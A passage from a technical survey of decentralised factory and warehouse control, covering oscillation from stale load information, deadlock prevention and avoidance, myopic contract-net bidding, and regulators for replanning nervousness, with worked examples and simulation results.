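One remedy is to make the status reports deliberately unreliable. In Metzler and colleagues' model, if each client is told the wrong line is shorter with probability *q*, the size of the swings is multiplied by 1 − 2*q*. With *q* = 0.25, they are half as large. With *q* = 0.5, the reports contain no information, so clients choose at random and the line lengths fluctuate randomly. Above 0.5, clients gather at the busier server. The random fluctuations are already noticeable at lower values of *q*, and where the original swings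 involved only a few requests, they can add more variation than the false reports remove.

False reports also make it harder for clients to compensate for real differences between the servers. Suppose that a share *b* of the clients always uses server 1, whatever its line. The others can make up for this only if *q* is no higher than

(1 − 2*b*) / (2 − 2*b*)

With 20% of clients fixed on server 1, the limit is 37.5%. Above it, the line at server 2 will eventually run empty. The same problem arises if one server slows down because of a hardware fault, so operators have to set *q* low enough to leave room for such changes.

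A server can instead reject requests at random, and the client then tries the other server. If each server rejects a fixed share *r* of requests, this affects the swings in the same way as false reports with *q* = *r*/(1 + *r*). Rejecting half of all requests therefore has the same effect as making one report in three false. As *r* approaches 1, the swings nearly vanish, but each request goes back and forth between the servers many times before one accepts it.

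Metzler and colleagues got better results by making the probability of rejection proportional to the length of the server's line. The busier server then rejects more requests, which evens out the lines and limits the random wandering. However, the rule has to suit the number of clients. If the rejection rate rises too steeply with line length, both servers turn away nearly all new requests while many clients still wait for service.

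Klein and colleagues tested this kind of rejection with 20 clients and two servers. Processing a task and delivering a message each took 20 time units. The table shows the average time to complete a task, its standard deviation, and the share of requests the servers rejected.

| Age of status information | No rejection | Rejection always on | Rejection only when swings appear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current | 160 ± 4, 0% | 160 ± 6, 33% | 160 ± 4, 0% |
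| 50 units | 160 ± 7, 0% | 160 ± 6, 34% | 160 ± 6, 29% |
| 100 units | 167 ± 8, 0% | 161 ± 6, 35% | 161 ± 6, 33% |

With information 100 units old, rejecting about a third of all requests made tasks finish sooner on average. With current information there were no swings to damp, so rejection only added messages and made completion times more variable. To avoid these drawbacks, each server in the last column recorded its load every 20 units, searched the latest 30 readings for a regular cycle, and rejected requests only if it found a strong one.

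Changes in total demand can also make load rise and fall in a regular cycle. Klein and colleagues distinguished the two causes by comparing the loads on the two servers, which rise and fall together when total demand changes but move in opposite directions when the cycle comes from old information. Their servers used this comparison to avoid reacting to ordinary changes in demand.

The benefit was larger when crowding reduced the quality of service. In a second simulation, each server offered 15 places, like seats in a cinema, and later arrivals got worse ones. Information 100 units old reduced the average quality from 9.6 to 7.6. Constant rejection restored it to 9.6, but completed tasks fell from 331 to 300. Rejecting requests only during swings gave a quality of 9.3 and 305 completed tasks. Klein and colleagues had not yet tested more than two servers. A machine in a flat factory could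 apply the same rule using its own queue length and recent loads. If it rejects the request before the part sets off, the rejection adds only extra messages and some waiting.

### Slower reactions and local controllers

The simplest way to damp the swings is to have agents reconsider less often. In the Huberman–Hogg model, halving *a* doubles the delay at which oscillation starts. Billard found the same relation for two simulated players that learned from wins and losses which action to take and whether to form a group. Each player had only old information about the other's habits. In one game, with a learning rate of 0.1, the equation predicted that swings would die out at a delay of 100 steps and persist at 150. It predicted the same swings for a learning rate of 0.01 and a delay of 1,500 steps, because they depend on the product of learning rate and delay. At very long delays, the behavior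 began to look chaotic.

Slow reactions are a disadvantage when conditions really change. If a machine breaks down, agents that rarely reconsider will keep choosing it for longer. Designers can partly avoid this problem by sending urgent news, such as a breakdown, immediately and slowing only routine load balancing.

Another possibility is to give every unit its own controller, so that information doesn't have to travel far. Youssefmir and Huberman, in *Local Controls for Large Assemblies of Nonlinear Elements*, simulated a row of 50 chaotic elements that disturbed their neighbors. Each controller used only the state of its own element and acted only when that element came near the target. With a coupling strength of 0.205 between neighbors, the whole row typically reached the target within about 10,000 steps. At 0.208, it did not reach the target within 200,000 steps in any of 50 trials.

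Youssefmir and Huberman attribute this sharp change to two competing processes. Controllers capture elements that come close to the target, while uncontrolled elements push their neighbors away from it. With strong coupling, elements escape faster than the controllers can capture them. The elements were abstract equations that did not choose between machines, so the figures can't be applied to a factory, but they suggest that local control may fail abruptly when units start to affect each other a little more strongly.

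### Supervisors that react late

Youssefmir and Huberman preferred local controllers partly because a central one would receive its information late, and the delay could make it unstable. Itkin (2026), in *Delayed Repression and Emergent Instability in Adaptive Multi-Agent Systems*, showed that a supervisor's own delay can start oscillation in a population that would otherwise be stable. In Itkin's model, agents either keep to the rules or break them. Breaking them brings a net gain *b*, but it costs *C* if the supervisor punishes the agent. The share *x* of rule-breakers changes according to

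d*x*/d*t* = *x*(1 − *x*) [*b* − *C* *q*(*x*(*t* − *T*))]

where *q* is now the probability of punishment, which rises with the share of rule-breakers that the supervisor observed *T* time units ago. At the equilibrium share, *x*\*, the expected punishment exactly cancels the gain. Without a delay, this equilibrium is always stable. With one, rule-breaking spreads before the punishment rises, and the punishment then continues after most agents have stopped. Swings begin when the delay exceeds

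π / [2*k* *b* *x*\*(1 − *x*\*)(1 − *b*/*C*)]

where *k* is the sharpness of the supervisor's response, meaning how abruptly it switches from tolerance to punishment. In Itkin's example, with *b* = 2, *C* = 7, *k* = 10 and an equilibrium of 63% rule-breakers, the limit is 0.47 time units. Itkin also proved that the swings start small just above the limit and that they settle into a regular cycle.

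Itkin then simulated a network of 240 agents, with 50 runs for each setting. In the first kind of population, agents had fixed habits and ignored the supervisor. In the second, they followed a simple threshold policy, breaking the rules whenever the last alarm level was low. In the third, they learned from rewards and punishments. The table gives the percentage of runs in which the share of serious rule-breakers rose above 40% during the second half of the run.

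| Supervisor's delay, in steps | Fixed habits | Threshold rule | Learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 10% |
| 4 | 0% | 80% | 18% |
| 8 | 0% | 96% | 32% |
| 20 | 0% | 96% | 66% |

Threshold agents were stable in every run without a delay, so the delay alone caused their swings. Agents with fixed habits could not oscillate this way because they did not react to the supervisor. Itkin attributes the learners' partial resistance to their memory of past punishments, which made them slower to exploit a low alarm. With a cut-off of 50% instead of 40%, the figure for threshold agents at a delay of 20 falls to 64%, but the order of the three kinds stays the same. All of these agents followed very simple programs, and none used a language model.

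At a delay of 15 steps, the share of runs with learning agents that crossed the cut-off rose from 16% with the most gradual response to 64% with the sharpest. Itkin also tried a supervisor that learned how hard to punish from equally old information. The share of runs that crossed the cut-off fell from 32% to 20%, but with so few runs the difference could be due to chance.

Kumar and Seidman's supervisors avoid this problem because each one acts on the current queues of its own machine. A supervisor that has to collect reports from a whole plant can't act on current information. Itkin recommends shortening the supervisor's delay before trying to make the agents less adaptive, and using a gradual response instead of a sharp threshold. However, a gradual response is slower to stop a real surge in rule-breaking.

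## Formal methods for deadlock among machines and vehicles

A plant can deadlock when it runs out of room for waiting parts. In a manual workshop, someone can move a part out of the way so that work continues. Reveliotis argues in *Algebraic Deadlock Avoidance Policies for Sequential Resource Allocation Systems* that a fully automated plant needs a solution built into its design. The theory of deadlock came from computing, where programs that shared disks and files had run into the same problem.

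Coffman, Elphick and Shoshani, in *System Deadlocks* (1971), listed four conditions that must all hold for a deadlock. In factory terms, they are:

1. A place on a machine or in a buffer holds only one part at a time.
2. A part keeps its place while it waits for the next one.
3. Nobody removes a part to make way for another.
4. There is a circle of parts, each waiting for a place that the next part in the circle occupies.

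The second condition is hard to avoid in a factory because, as Reveliotis notes, a physical part always has to be somewhere.

### Two machines and two parts

In the smallest case, two machines hold one part each. Part A goes from machine 1 to machine 2, and part B goes from machine 2 to machine 1. Until one of them reaches its second machine, there are four possible states:

| Machine 1 | Machine 2 | What can happen next |
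|---|---|---|
| Empty | Empty | Either part can enter |
| A | Empty | A can move on to machine 2 |
| Empty | B | B can move on to machine 1 |
| A | B | Nothing: each part needs the other's place |

Only the last state is a deadlock, and one rule prevents it. An A part may enter machine 1 only if machine 2 holds no B part, and a B part may enter machine 2 only if machine 1 holds no A part.

The rule reduces output. Suppose every step takes ten minutes and A and B parts alternate. Each part must finish on both machines before the next can start, so the cell finishes two parts every 40 minutes and each machine is idle half the time. A long run of A parts would keep both machines busy, but B parts would have to wait. If A parts kept arriving and always went first, a B part might never get in, so preventing deadlock doesn't guarantee that every part gets processed.

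### Prevention

Prevention makes one of the four conditions impossible from the start. Coffman and colleagues describe three ways to do this. The first is to have each job claim everything it needs before it begins. An A part would reserve both machines, and machine 2 would stand idle while machine 1 worked on the part.

The second is to number the machines and let a part request only machines with higher numbers than those it already holds. A circle of waiting parts can't form, because at least one of them would have to hold a higher-numbered machine while waiting for a lower-numbered one. An A part's route already follows the numbering. A B part has to reserve machine 1 before machine 2 and keep machine 1 idle while machine 2 works on it. A run of B parts therefore can't keep both machines busy, though a run of A parts still can.

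The third is to make a job give up what it holds whenever the controller refuses its next request. This works for a computer's processor, which can save its state and resume later, but a part that gives up its machine has to be put somewhere else.

Reveliotis describes how industry applied prevention. Most automated cells made one type of part at a time, so that all the work flowed in one direction. Designers of vehicle systems often split the floor into separate one-way loops. Both methods avoid deadlock, but making parts in batches gives up the flexibility that automation was meant to provide. In the loops, vehicles must hand over loads at the junctions, and a slow vehicle holds up all those behind it.

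### Avoidance and the banker's algorithm

Avoidance leaves all four conditions possible and checks each request as it comes. The best-known method is the banker's algorithm, which Habermann published in 1969. It works as follows:

1. Each job declares in advance the most it will ever need at one time.
2. When a job makes a request, the controller calculates what would be left if it granted the request.
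3. It looks for a job that could get everything it might still need from what is left. It assumes that this job finishes and returns all it holds, and then looks for the next job that could finish.
4. If all the jobs can finish in some order, the controller grants the request. Otherwise the job has to wait.

For example, suppose a shop has ten identical clamps. Job X holds four and may need eight in total, while job Y holds three and may need six. Three clamps are free. If X requests one more, the controller refuses, because only two clamps would be left and each job might still need three. If Y requests one more, the controller grants it. Y would then need at most the two clamps still free, and once it finished, X could have the four it might still need.

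In the two-machine cell, each part declares that it needs both machines. If an A part is on machine 1, the algorithm keeps a B part off machine 2, just as the simple rule does.

The check is quick, but Lawley and Reveliotis explain in *Deadlock Avoidance for Sequential Resource Allocation Systems* that it is conservative because it assumes every job will need its full declared maximum at once, even if the job has already used and returned some of it. Manufacturing researchers therefore tended to dismiss the algorithm. *The application and evaluation of Banker's algorithm for deadlock-free buffer space allocation* (1998) adapted it to factory buffers and found it "not overly conservative" there. A factory has better information than an operating system because each part's route lists the machines it will visit.

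Software often lacks such a list. A University of Virginia course text says its author knows of no modern software that uses the banker's algorithm, partly because maximum needs can be hard to predict. It describes fixed rules as far more common. Where those are not reliable enough, operating systems more often detect the deadlock, kill a process and restart it.

The banker's algorithm also needs a controller that can see all the resources, which flat control lacks. *A Family of Distributed Deadlock Avoidance Protocols and their Reachable State Spaces* describes general deadlock avoidance without a central controller as impractical, because the units would have to exchange too many messages. It presents algorithms that use only local data but require advance knowledge of the sequences in which programs may call one another. Knowing routes in advance can therefore partly replace a central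 controller.

### Parts and machines as tokens

Much of the factory research uses Petri nets, diagrams in which tokens move between circles called places. A token in one place might stand for an A part on machine 1, and a token in another might mean that machine 2 is free. A move can happen only if every place it draws on has a token. Moving the A part to machine 2 uses up the "machine 2 free" token and puts one in the "machine 1 free" place. In the deadlock, both "free" places are empty, so neither part can move.

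*Deadlock Avoidance in Flexible Manufacturing Systems with Concurrently Competing Process Flows* (Banaszak and Krogh, 1990) uses such a net to define deadlock for jobs that compete for machines. It gives an algorithm that blocks some moves the net would otherwise allow, and proves that the algorithm avoids deadlock. *A Petri net based deadlock prevention policy for flexible manufacturing systems* (Ezpeleta, Colom and Martínez, 1995) traces deadlock in a broad class of these nets to groups of places that have lost all their tokens and can never regain any. In the two-machine cell, the group consists of the two "free" places and the places for parts on their second machine.

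Engineers can prevent this by adding extra places whose tokens keep the group from emptying. One extra token is enough for the two-machine cell. A part takes the token when it enters its first machine and returns it when it moves to its second. This has the same effect as the simple rule, but engineers can derive it from the net before the cell runs, and the controller only has to count tokens.

### When an exact check is hard

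The two-machine cell is easy to control because every state is either a deadlock or one from which all the parts can finish. Larger cells can also have states that are not deadlocks but from which the parts cannot all finish. Reveliotis's example is a robotic cell with three stations that hold one part each. One type of part visits stations 1, 2 and 3, and the other visits them in reverse order.

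Suppose a part of the first type is on station 1 and a part of the second type is on station 3. Station 2 is free, so either part can still move. But whichever part moves there will need the other part's station, and the other part will need station 2, so a deadlock is already certain. A controller that only checked whether the next move would cause an immediate deadlock would have let both parts in.

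A state is safe if some sequence of moves lets every part finish. The least restrictive controller would allow every move that leads to a safe state, so it must determine which states are safe. Lawley and Reveliotis proved that this problem is NP-complete, even if every part has a fixed route and occupies one machine at a time. Checking whether a proposed sequence lets every part finish is quick, but researchers believe no method can find such a sequence quickly in every case. The proof turns a standard logic puzzle into a factory whose parts can all finish only if the puzzle has a solution. A puzzle with *m* variables and *n* clauses becomes a factory with 2*m* + 7*n* + 2 parts.

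Detecting an existing deadlock is much easier. If a layout has no states like the one in the three-station cell, the controller needs to look only one move ahead, and it never refuses a safe move. Lawley and Reveliotis list several layouts for which this is true:

- Every machine and buffer has room for at least two parts.
- Every machine has its own input buffer and output buffer.
- Parts can wait in a central buffer, even if it has only one place.
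- Every part returns to a central buffer or robot after each operation, and there is room for at least two parts there.

If station 2 had two places, both parts in the three-station cell could move in, then continue in opposite directions.

A buffer can also recover lost output. In the two-machine cell, one buffer place lets an A part and a B part start together and then swap machines. If moving them takes no time, the cell finishes two parts every 20 minutes instead of every 40. The controller still has to look ahead, because if the A part moves into the buffer and another A part enters machine 1 before the B part does, all three are stuck. For many plants, a little extra buffer space may be a better investment than a more elaborate algorithm.

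For other layouts, engineers can use faster rules, such as those in *Polynomial-complexity deadlock avoidance policies for sequential resource allocation systems* (Reveliotis, Lawley and Ferreira, 1997), but these also refuse some safe moves. These guarantees also depend on the machines working. If machine 2 breaks down while an A part is waiting for it, that part keeps machine 1 occupied, and everything that needs machine 1 has to wait. Bagheri, Aghaazizi and Doustmohammadi (2024), in *A Novel Supervisory Control Algorithm to Avoid Deadlock in a Manufacturing System*, therefore add possible failures to the Petri net before working out which states to forbid.

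### Detection and recovery

The remaining option is to let deadlocks happen and then clear them. The controller records which part occupies each place and which place that part needs next, then searches the record for a circle of parts waiting for each other's places. In the two-machine cell, it would find that the A part on machine 1 is waiting for machine 2, which holds the B part waiting for machine 1. A robot could put the B part on a spare rack, move the A part to machine 2 and then load the B part onto machine 1.

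When several machines are identical, a circle of waiting jobs doesn't prove a deadlock, because a job outside the circle may soon free one of the machines. Coffman and colleagues give a test similar to the banker's algorithm, except that it uses the jobs' current requests instead of their maximum needs. The test crosses out every job that could finish, and any that remain are deadlocked. The controller can then assign a penalty to each possible removal and choose the set that frees the remaining jobs at the lowest total penalty.

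Detection and recovery needs no advance knowledge of routes and doesn't hold back any part as a precaution. It does need a way to remove a part from the deadlock and somewhere to put it, and production stops in the meantime. Reveliotis (2000), in *Avoidance versus detection and recovery problem in buffer-space allocation*, treats the choice between avoidance and detection and recovery as an optimization problem, since the better method depends on the plant.

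### Vehicles in warehouse aisles

Automated vehicles deadlock in the same way as parts, except that they wait for stretches of aisle instead of machines. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Deadlock Handling among Autonomous Mobile Robots* (Müller, 2025) compares the three kinds of remedy in a simulated warehouse, using experiments first published in 2020 and 2021. The first series used three to nine vehicles, six layouts and aisles of 15 to 45 meters, with ten runs of eight simulated hours for each setting.

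In one layout, prevention meant one-way routes and only one vehicle in each storage aisle at a time. Throughput fell significantly with more than about five to seven vehicles, because they spent longer waiting. Avoidance tended to keep throughput higher with many vehicles and long aisles.

In another layout, detection and recovery led to shorter waits than avoidance in the 30- and 45-meter aisles, but to longer waits in 15-meter aisles with up to six vehicles. It cleared hundreds of deadlocks per eight-hour run. Each one required a detour of about 20 meters on average, so 300 deadlocks would add about six kilometers of travel.

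In the second series, which added breakdowns, avoidance consistently had the highest throughput. When vehicles were available 99% of the time and repairs took five minutes on average, avoidance reached up to 120 units per hour with seven vehicles, which prevention could not match even with ten. Recovery kept up when breakdowns were few and short, but fell behind when they were frequent and long. No method was best in every setting, so an engineer would have to simulate the specific layout to choose one.

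Lin, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *OpenRing*, tested one-step look-ahead on much busier floors. Their simulated vehicles drive on one-way stretches of aisle that meet at crossings. Each stretch has room for two stopped vehicles, so eight badly placed vehicles can close a ring around a block. A planning program proposes routes and the order in which vehicles should cross, and a separate guard checks every move:

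1. If the next stretch is full, the vehicle waits.
2. If the stretch would still have a free place after the move, the guard allows the move.
3. If the vehicle would take the last place, the guard looks at where the first vehicle in that stretch is going, then at the first vehicle in the stretch after that, and so on.
4. If this chain leads back to its starting point through full stretches only, the guard refuses the move. If it reaches a free place or an exit, the guard allows it.

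The guard checks route changes in a similar way. Lin and colleagues proved that no ring of full stretches can form, whatever the planner proposes. They also proved that the guard rejects only the proposals that any rule would have to reject to ensure that the floor can still clear after the planner fails.

Lin and colleagues ran three planners on eight floor layouts, with and without the guard and a time limit on the planned order. The planners deadlocked in 80 of 126 runs without these safeguards and in none with them. When vehicles crossed in order of arrival, all 36 runs on the grid floors deadlocked. In one 600-second physics simulation, they switched the planner off after 200 seconds. Traffic continued, with 29 deliveries per minute instead of 31.

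The guarantee holds even when information is out of date. When the coordinating program permits a vehicle to move, it immediately counts the vehicle in the next stretch, so the guard's counts come from the program's own decisions. A delayed position report can slow traffic, but it can't make a full stretch look free.

A deadlock can also occur when every stretch has room. If a crossing must wait for a particular vehicle and that vehicle is late, the others queue behind an empty stretch. In a run with a different control method that enforced the planned order, all 72 vehicles were standing still by second 248. In *OpenRing*, the planned order therefore lapses once a crossing has been idle for ten seconds, and any vehicle whose move is safe may then go. Under heavy disturbance, following the planned order with this time limit gave 12% more throughput than ignoring the order altogether.

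The guarantee limits traffic. Suppose vehicles may stop at any time but must never block a crossing. A stretch with *B* places that takes *T* seconds to drive along can then carry at most

*B* / *T*

vehicles per second, whatever control rule the operator uses. With two places and a five-second drive, the limit is 24 vehicles per minute. In practice the loss was small. In an idealized model with perfect timing and routes with several turns, *OpenRing* delivered 98.9% of arriving vehicles, while the two best planners without the guard delivered 99.8% and 99.1%. When vehicles stopped unexpectedly and position reports were late, it delivered more than a planner that recalculated routes periodically without a guard, in all 12 paired runs.

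The proofs require at least two places in every stretch of aisle. With only one, a floor can reach a state like the one in the three-station cell, where vehicles can still move but can't all get out. Lin and colleagues prove only that traffic as a whole keeps moving. An individual vehicle could wait indefinitely, like the B parts outside the two-machine cell, unless the operator adds a rule that gives every vehicle a turn.

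## Simulations of short-sighted bidding and nervous replanning

A factory that never locks up can still finish its work much later than necessary. In a contract net, where machines bid for each task and the best bid wins, this can happen even if every bid is truthful and exact.

Suppose two jobs are waiting and two machines are free. Job 1 takes 4 minutes on machine 1 or 5 minutes on machine 2. Job 2 takes 4 minutes on machine 1 or 20 minutes on machine 2. The manager announces job 1 first, and machine 1 wins it with a bid of 4 against 5. When the manager announces job 2, machine 1 has to add the 4 minutes it will spend on job 1, so it bids 8. Machine 2 bids 20, so machine 1 wins again and finishes job 2 at minute 8. Machine 2 has done nothing. There were four ways to assign the jobs:

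| Job 1 goes to | Job 2 goes to | Last job finishes at minute |
|---|---|---|
| Machine 1 | Machine 1 | 8 |
| Machine 1 | Machine 2 | 20 |
| Machine 2 | Machine 1 | 5 |
| Machine 2 | Machine 2 | 25 |

The best plan gives job 1 to its slower machine. Job 1 then finishes one minute later, but job 2 finishes four minutes sooner. The manager misses this plan because it compares the bids for one job at a time, and the bids for job 1 don't show that job 2 needs machine 1 far more. If the manager announced job 2 first, machine 1 would win it, job 1 would go to machine 2, and both jobs would finish by minute 5. The outcome therefore depends on the order of the announcements, which may be accidental.

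### Myopia in time and toward other agents

Zambrano Rey and colleagues distinguish two kinds of myopia. Social myopia limits how much information about other units a unit gathers and uses. Temporal myopia limits how far ahead it estimates the results of a decision.

In the example, job 2 is already waiting, so the myopia is social. If job 2 arrives at minute 1 instead, only a forecast could have taken it into account at minute 0, so the myopia is temporal. The loss is the same, because machine 1 still finishes job 2 at minute 8, when both jobs could have been done by minute 5 if job 1 had gone to machine 2.

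Zambrano Rey's (2014) doctoral thesis on flexible manufacturing systems (FMS), *Reducing myopic behavior in FMS control*, treats the two kinds of short-sightedness as closely related, because the later effects of a decision depend on how other units react to it. The thesis also notes that short-sighted units can respond quickly when something goes wrong, because they need little information and computing.

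Zambrano Rey and colleagues simulated how a flexible manufacturing system assigns its work, comparing purely reactive strategies with mechanisms meant to counter both kinds of myopia. The mechanisms performed better, which the researchers attributed to a planning horizon and a search for consensus between local and global objectives.

### Experiments on the Valenciennes cell

The thesis contains detailed experiments on an assembly cell at the University of Valenciennes in northern France. Self-propelled shuttles carry products around a one-way conveyor with several branches. One station loads and unloads the shuttles, three assembly stations mount components, and a fourth assembly station is optional. The products are letters, such as B, E, L and T, built from small components. Each mounting operation takes 20 seconds, and at least two stations can do it, so the shuttles have to choose between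 stations.

Under flat control, each shuttle's program chose the next station by one of two rules:

- **Potential fields.** Each station broadcasts a number for its attractiveness, which depends on its services, queue and availability and weakens with distance. At every junction, the shuttle heads for the strongest signal.
- **First available machine.** The shuttle picks the station with the least work left, counting the product on the station and those in its queue, and then takes the shortest route.

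The second rule resembles a contract net in which the bid is only the waiting time, but neither rule is a contract net. The experiments therefore measure the effect of choosing machines short-sightedly in general.

Zambrano Rey then added a supervisor that simulated the cell and searched for a better plan, which the shuttles had to follow. In one version, the supervisor decided when each product entered the cell, using Duffie and Prabhu's arrival-time control. In another, it chose the station for each operation with a genetic algorithm, a search that repeatedly combines and varies the best plans found so far. A third version did both, and in all three the shuttles chose their own routes between stations.

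The simulated orders contained 4 to 28 products, with three or four assembly stations in use. Zambrano Rey ran each supervised setting ten times, but each flat setting only once because its results hardly varied. He measured myopia as the variance of the completion times, the average squared distance from their mean. A low variance means the products finish close together, which is useful if they ship together.

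When the supervisor controlled only the entry times, it reduced the variance until the cell was saturated, at 28 products with three assembly stations. When it chose the stations and each order contained a single product type, the variance fell by at least about 79%. When it made both decisions and the orders were mixed, the variance fell by at least 75% with three assembly stations and at least 65% with four.

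These percentages make the improvement look larger than it would if measured in time. In the two-job example, the better plan reduces the variance from 4 to 0.25, or by 94%, but the last job finishes only 38% sooner. A plan can even lower the variance by delaying the early products. The comparison also favors the supervisor, which searched for plans with low variance, while the local rules were not designed to reduce it.

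The flat system also deadlocked, which is a failure whichever measure is used. This happened when the simulated cell had 28 products, three assembly stations and the first-available-machine rule. Whenever a place opened in a station's queue, all the products chose that station, and they eventually blocked the conveyor around it. This did not happen under the supervisor's plan.

A second set of simulations took one assembly station out of service without warning. The supervisor replanned when the station stopped and again when it came back. Zambrano Rey compared a supervisor that set only the entry times, leaving the choice of station to potential fields, with one that made both decisions. The comparison excluded purely flat control because the local rules ignore due dates. The score is based on squared deviations from the due dates, so lower is better.

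| Products | Supervisor sets entry times only | Supervisor also chooses stations |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 83.5 | 69.7 |
| 8 | 153.4 | 146.1 |
| 16 | 301.5 | 286.5 |
| 24 | 464.6 | 458.7 |
| 28 | 478.3 | 474.0 |

The extra planning helped noticeably with four products but hardly at all with 24 or more. A crowded cell with one station missing has few alternatives left, so a local rule produces nearly as good a plan with much less computing. Zambrano Rey concluded that the supervisor should ideally change its role, taking over the choice of stations only when this brings a significant gain.

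Zambrano Rey also ran the full supervisor on the real cell, with four and eight products. In normal operation, the actual score was 9% worse than predicted for four products and 13% worse for eight. With a station out of service for part of the run, the differences were 17% and 20%. The simulation used fixed travel times and left out communication delays and the time the conveyor's gates take to turn. Planning took about one second for four products and six seconds for eight. The tests on the real cell did not include flat control, so the large reductions in variance were shown only in simulation.

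### Repairs that keep the bidding

Researchers have also tried to make bidding itself less short-sighted, without handing the decision to a supervisor.

One way is to announce tasks in batches and compare combinations of awards. This finds the best plan if both jobs have already arrived. But if job 2 arrives *d* minutes after job 1, job 1 has to wait for it, and the last job finishes at minute *d* + 5. Without the wait, the last job would finish at minute 8 as long as *d* is at most 4. Waiting therefore gives an earlier finish only if *d* is less than 3, and if job 2 never arrives, waiting delays job 1 with no benefit.

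Batches also make the bids more complicated, because machine 1's bid for job 2 depends on whether it gets job 1. The number of possible assignments also grows quickly, reaching almost ten million for ten tasks with five possible machines each. Shaw's periodic bidding cycles avoid this by having each cell bid only on the task it prefers. In the example, however, machine 1 is equally fast at both jobs. If it bids on job 1, it wins, and job 2 gets no bids until the next cycle.

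Breakable commitments let a machine give up a task when a better match appears. Zambrano Rey describes work by Andersson and Sandholm on rules for withdrawing from such contracts. Suppose that job 2 arrives at minute 1, and machine 1 drops job 1 to take it. Job 1 then starts over on machine 2. If moving job 1 takes no time, both jobs finish by minute 6 instead of minute 8. Unlike waiting for a batch, this adds no delay if job 2 never arrives.

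But a half-machined part can't always start again on another machine, and the extra negotiation adds messages and delay. A designer also has to set the penalty for withdrawing. Units will abandon workable plans for tiny gains if it is too small, and won't ever withdraw if it is too large.

Look-ahead means estimating the consequences of an award before making it. In one method by Duffie and Prabhu, units test tentative schedules in a fast simulation that includes failures, announce how well each did, and carry out the best. Wang and colleagues used simulated completion times to adjust the order in which parts bid. Bidding order causes the loss in the two-job example. Lim and colleagues had machines forward a job's bids so the job's program could judge a whole route instead of only the next step.

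The main drawback is again the number of possibilities. A part with six operations and three capable machines for each has 729 possible routes, and its program has to record and compare all the bids it receives. Decisions also take longer if every alternative needs its own simulation. The benefit depends on what the simulation includes. The units remain myopic in time if it covers only a short period, and socially myopic if it leaves out most of the other units.

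Learning allows much of this computing to be done before production starts. Aissani and colleagues simulated a range of situations, derived guidelines on which simple priority rule worked best in each, and stored these in the programs that control the machines, so the machines can decide quickly. But Zambrano Rey calls it tedious to generate enough situations to learn from, and a machine may choose a poor rule in a situation that the examples did not cover.

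### When plans change too often

Breakable commitments and frequent new forecasts can lead to nervousness, which means replanning so often that it does harm. On the one-way conveyor at Valenciennes, a shuttle that changes its destination just after passing the right branch has to go around again. If it changes its destination once more, it may travel for a long time without doing any work. Each change can look like an improvement when the program makes it. Unlike the oscillation caused by delay, nervousness can occur even when the information is up to date.

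In *A Nervousness Regulator Framework for Dynamic Hybrid Control Architectures*, Jimenez, Bekrar and colleagues (2016) trace the term "nervousness" to the planning of materials and components, where it originally described plans for individual items that kept changing although the master schedule hardly did. Researchers in that field measured nervousness as the difference between the operations planned and those carried out. Others track an indicator over successive periods and look for a trend.

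In a cell like the one at Valenciennes, an engineer could count how often each product changes its intended station. Before calling the system nervous because of a high count, the engineer would also have to check whether fewer changes lead to better output, since some changes are useful, such as leaving the queue at a broken station.

Some researchers have built regulators that limit the changes. Barbosa, Leitão and colleagues (2012), in *Nervousness in dynamic self-organized holonic multi-agent systems*, based theirs on a standard industrial feedback controller, which responds to the current error, the accumulated past error and how fast the error is changing. The strength of the intervention can therefore depend on how nervous the system is. They tested the regulator in a simulated flexible manufacturing system.

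### A regulator that blocks one change in ten

Jimenez and colleagues tested a simpler regulator on a program that imitates the Valenciennes cell. The emulated cell made seven products. A central scheduler set the order in which they entered, and each product then followed either potential fields or the first-available-machine rule. This gives 2<sup>7</sup>, or 128, possible combinations, which the researchers called operating modes. They simulated every mode in advance and ranked the modes by how long it took to finish all the products.

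During production, a switching mechanism changed the mode. It was of the type that the same group had introduced in *Governance mechanism in control architectures for flexible manufacturing systems* (2015). With the regulator added, it worked as follows:

1. Every 20 time units, the mechanism checks how many products intend to use each station.
2. If any station has more than four, the mechanism proposes a move of two places in the ranking, toward more reactive modes.
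3. If every station has fewer than four, it proposes a move toward modes with a shorter predicted finishing time.
4. The regulator draws a random number between 0 and 1. If the number is above 0.9, it blocks the proposed move. Otherwise the move goes ahead.

Jimenez and colleagues ran the emulation 30 times with the regulator and 30 times without it. They also report a figure for a fixed mode.

| Control | Average time to finish all seven products |
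|---|---|
| Fixed mode | 607 |
| Switching, no regulator | 509 |
| Switching with regulator | 474 |

The regulator shortened production time by 7%, with a *p*-value of 0.05, the usual threshold for statistical significance. In a run of about 500 time units, the mechanism has only about 25 chances to switch, so the regulator would have blocked two or three changes per run. So few blocked changes seem unlikely to reliably save 35 time units, and a larger experiment could easily give a smaller effect.

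The test also provides little evidence about nervousness. Jimenez and colleagues call the random number a "nervousness indicator", but it has no connection to how often the products change their plans. They acknowledge that they did not demonstrate that constant switching causes nervousness or confirm a drop in changes of intention. A comparison with a mechanism that checked a little less often, say every 22 time units, would have helped to show whether the regulator does anything beyond reducing the number of switches.

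The larger gain, from 607 to 509, came from switching modes. But the runs started in the mode ranked 80th of 128. If the figure for a fixed mode refers to that starting mode, some of the gain may come from leaving a mediocre mode. An engineer who had already simulated all 128 modes could have started with the fastest.

### A public benchmark for control schemes

The Valenciennes cell is also the basis of a public benchmark for comparing control schemes. *Benchmarking flexible job-shop scheduling and control systems* (Trentesaux, Pach and colleagues, 2013) provides the cell's layout, its processing and travel times, 12 sets of orders and 17 disturbances. The disturbances include a rush order, a broken machine, a missing component and a failure of the communication network. A control system gets no stars if a disturbance makes it crash, one star if it finishes production despite the disturbance,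 and two if it also detects the disturbance and adjusts its plan.

Standard scheduling benchmarks assume that all data are known at the start, so they can't test how a system reacts to surprises. According to Trentesaux and colleagues, researchers had rarely used earlier benchmarks for control systems. Some covered only part of the problem or required a particular kind of control or simulator, and none came with complete data.

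For small orders, the benchmark also provides an absolute standard. Trentesaux and colleagues calculated that, with four shuttles, the cell needs at least 395 seconds to make the seven products that spell BELT and AIP. A control scheme that takes 450 seconds is therefore 14% slower than the optimum, even if it beats the scheme its designer chose for comparison. The calculation took more than an hour for less than seven minutes of production, so it is too slow for running the cell but still useful for judging control schemes. For orders of realistic size, it may be too slow even for that.

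Simulations on a shared cell also let researchers reproduce a failure such as the 28-product deadlock as often as they like, but small differences between schemes need careful interpretation. The regulator's 7% gain is smaller than the 9–20% errors that Zambrano Rey found between simulation and the real cell. However, the two figures use different measures, and an error that affects both schemes equally would not change which one is better.

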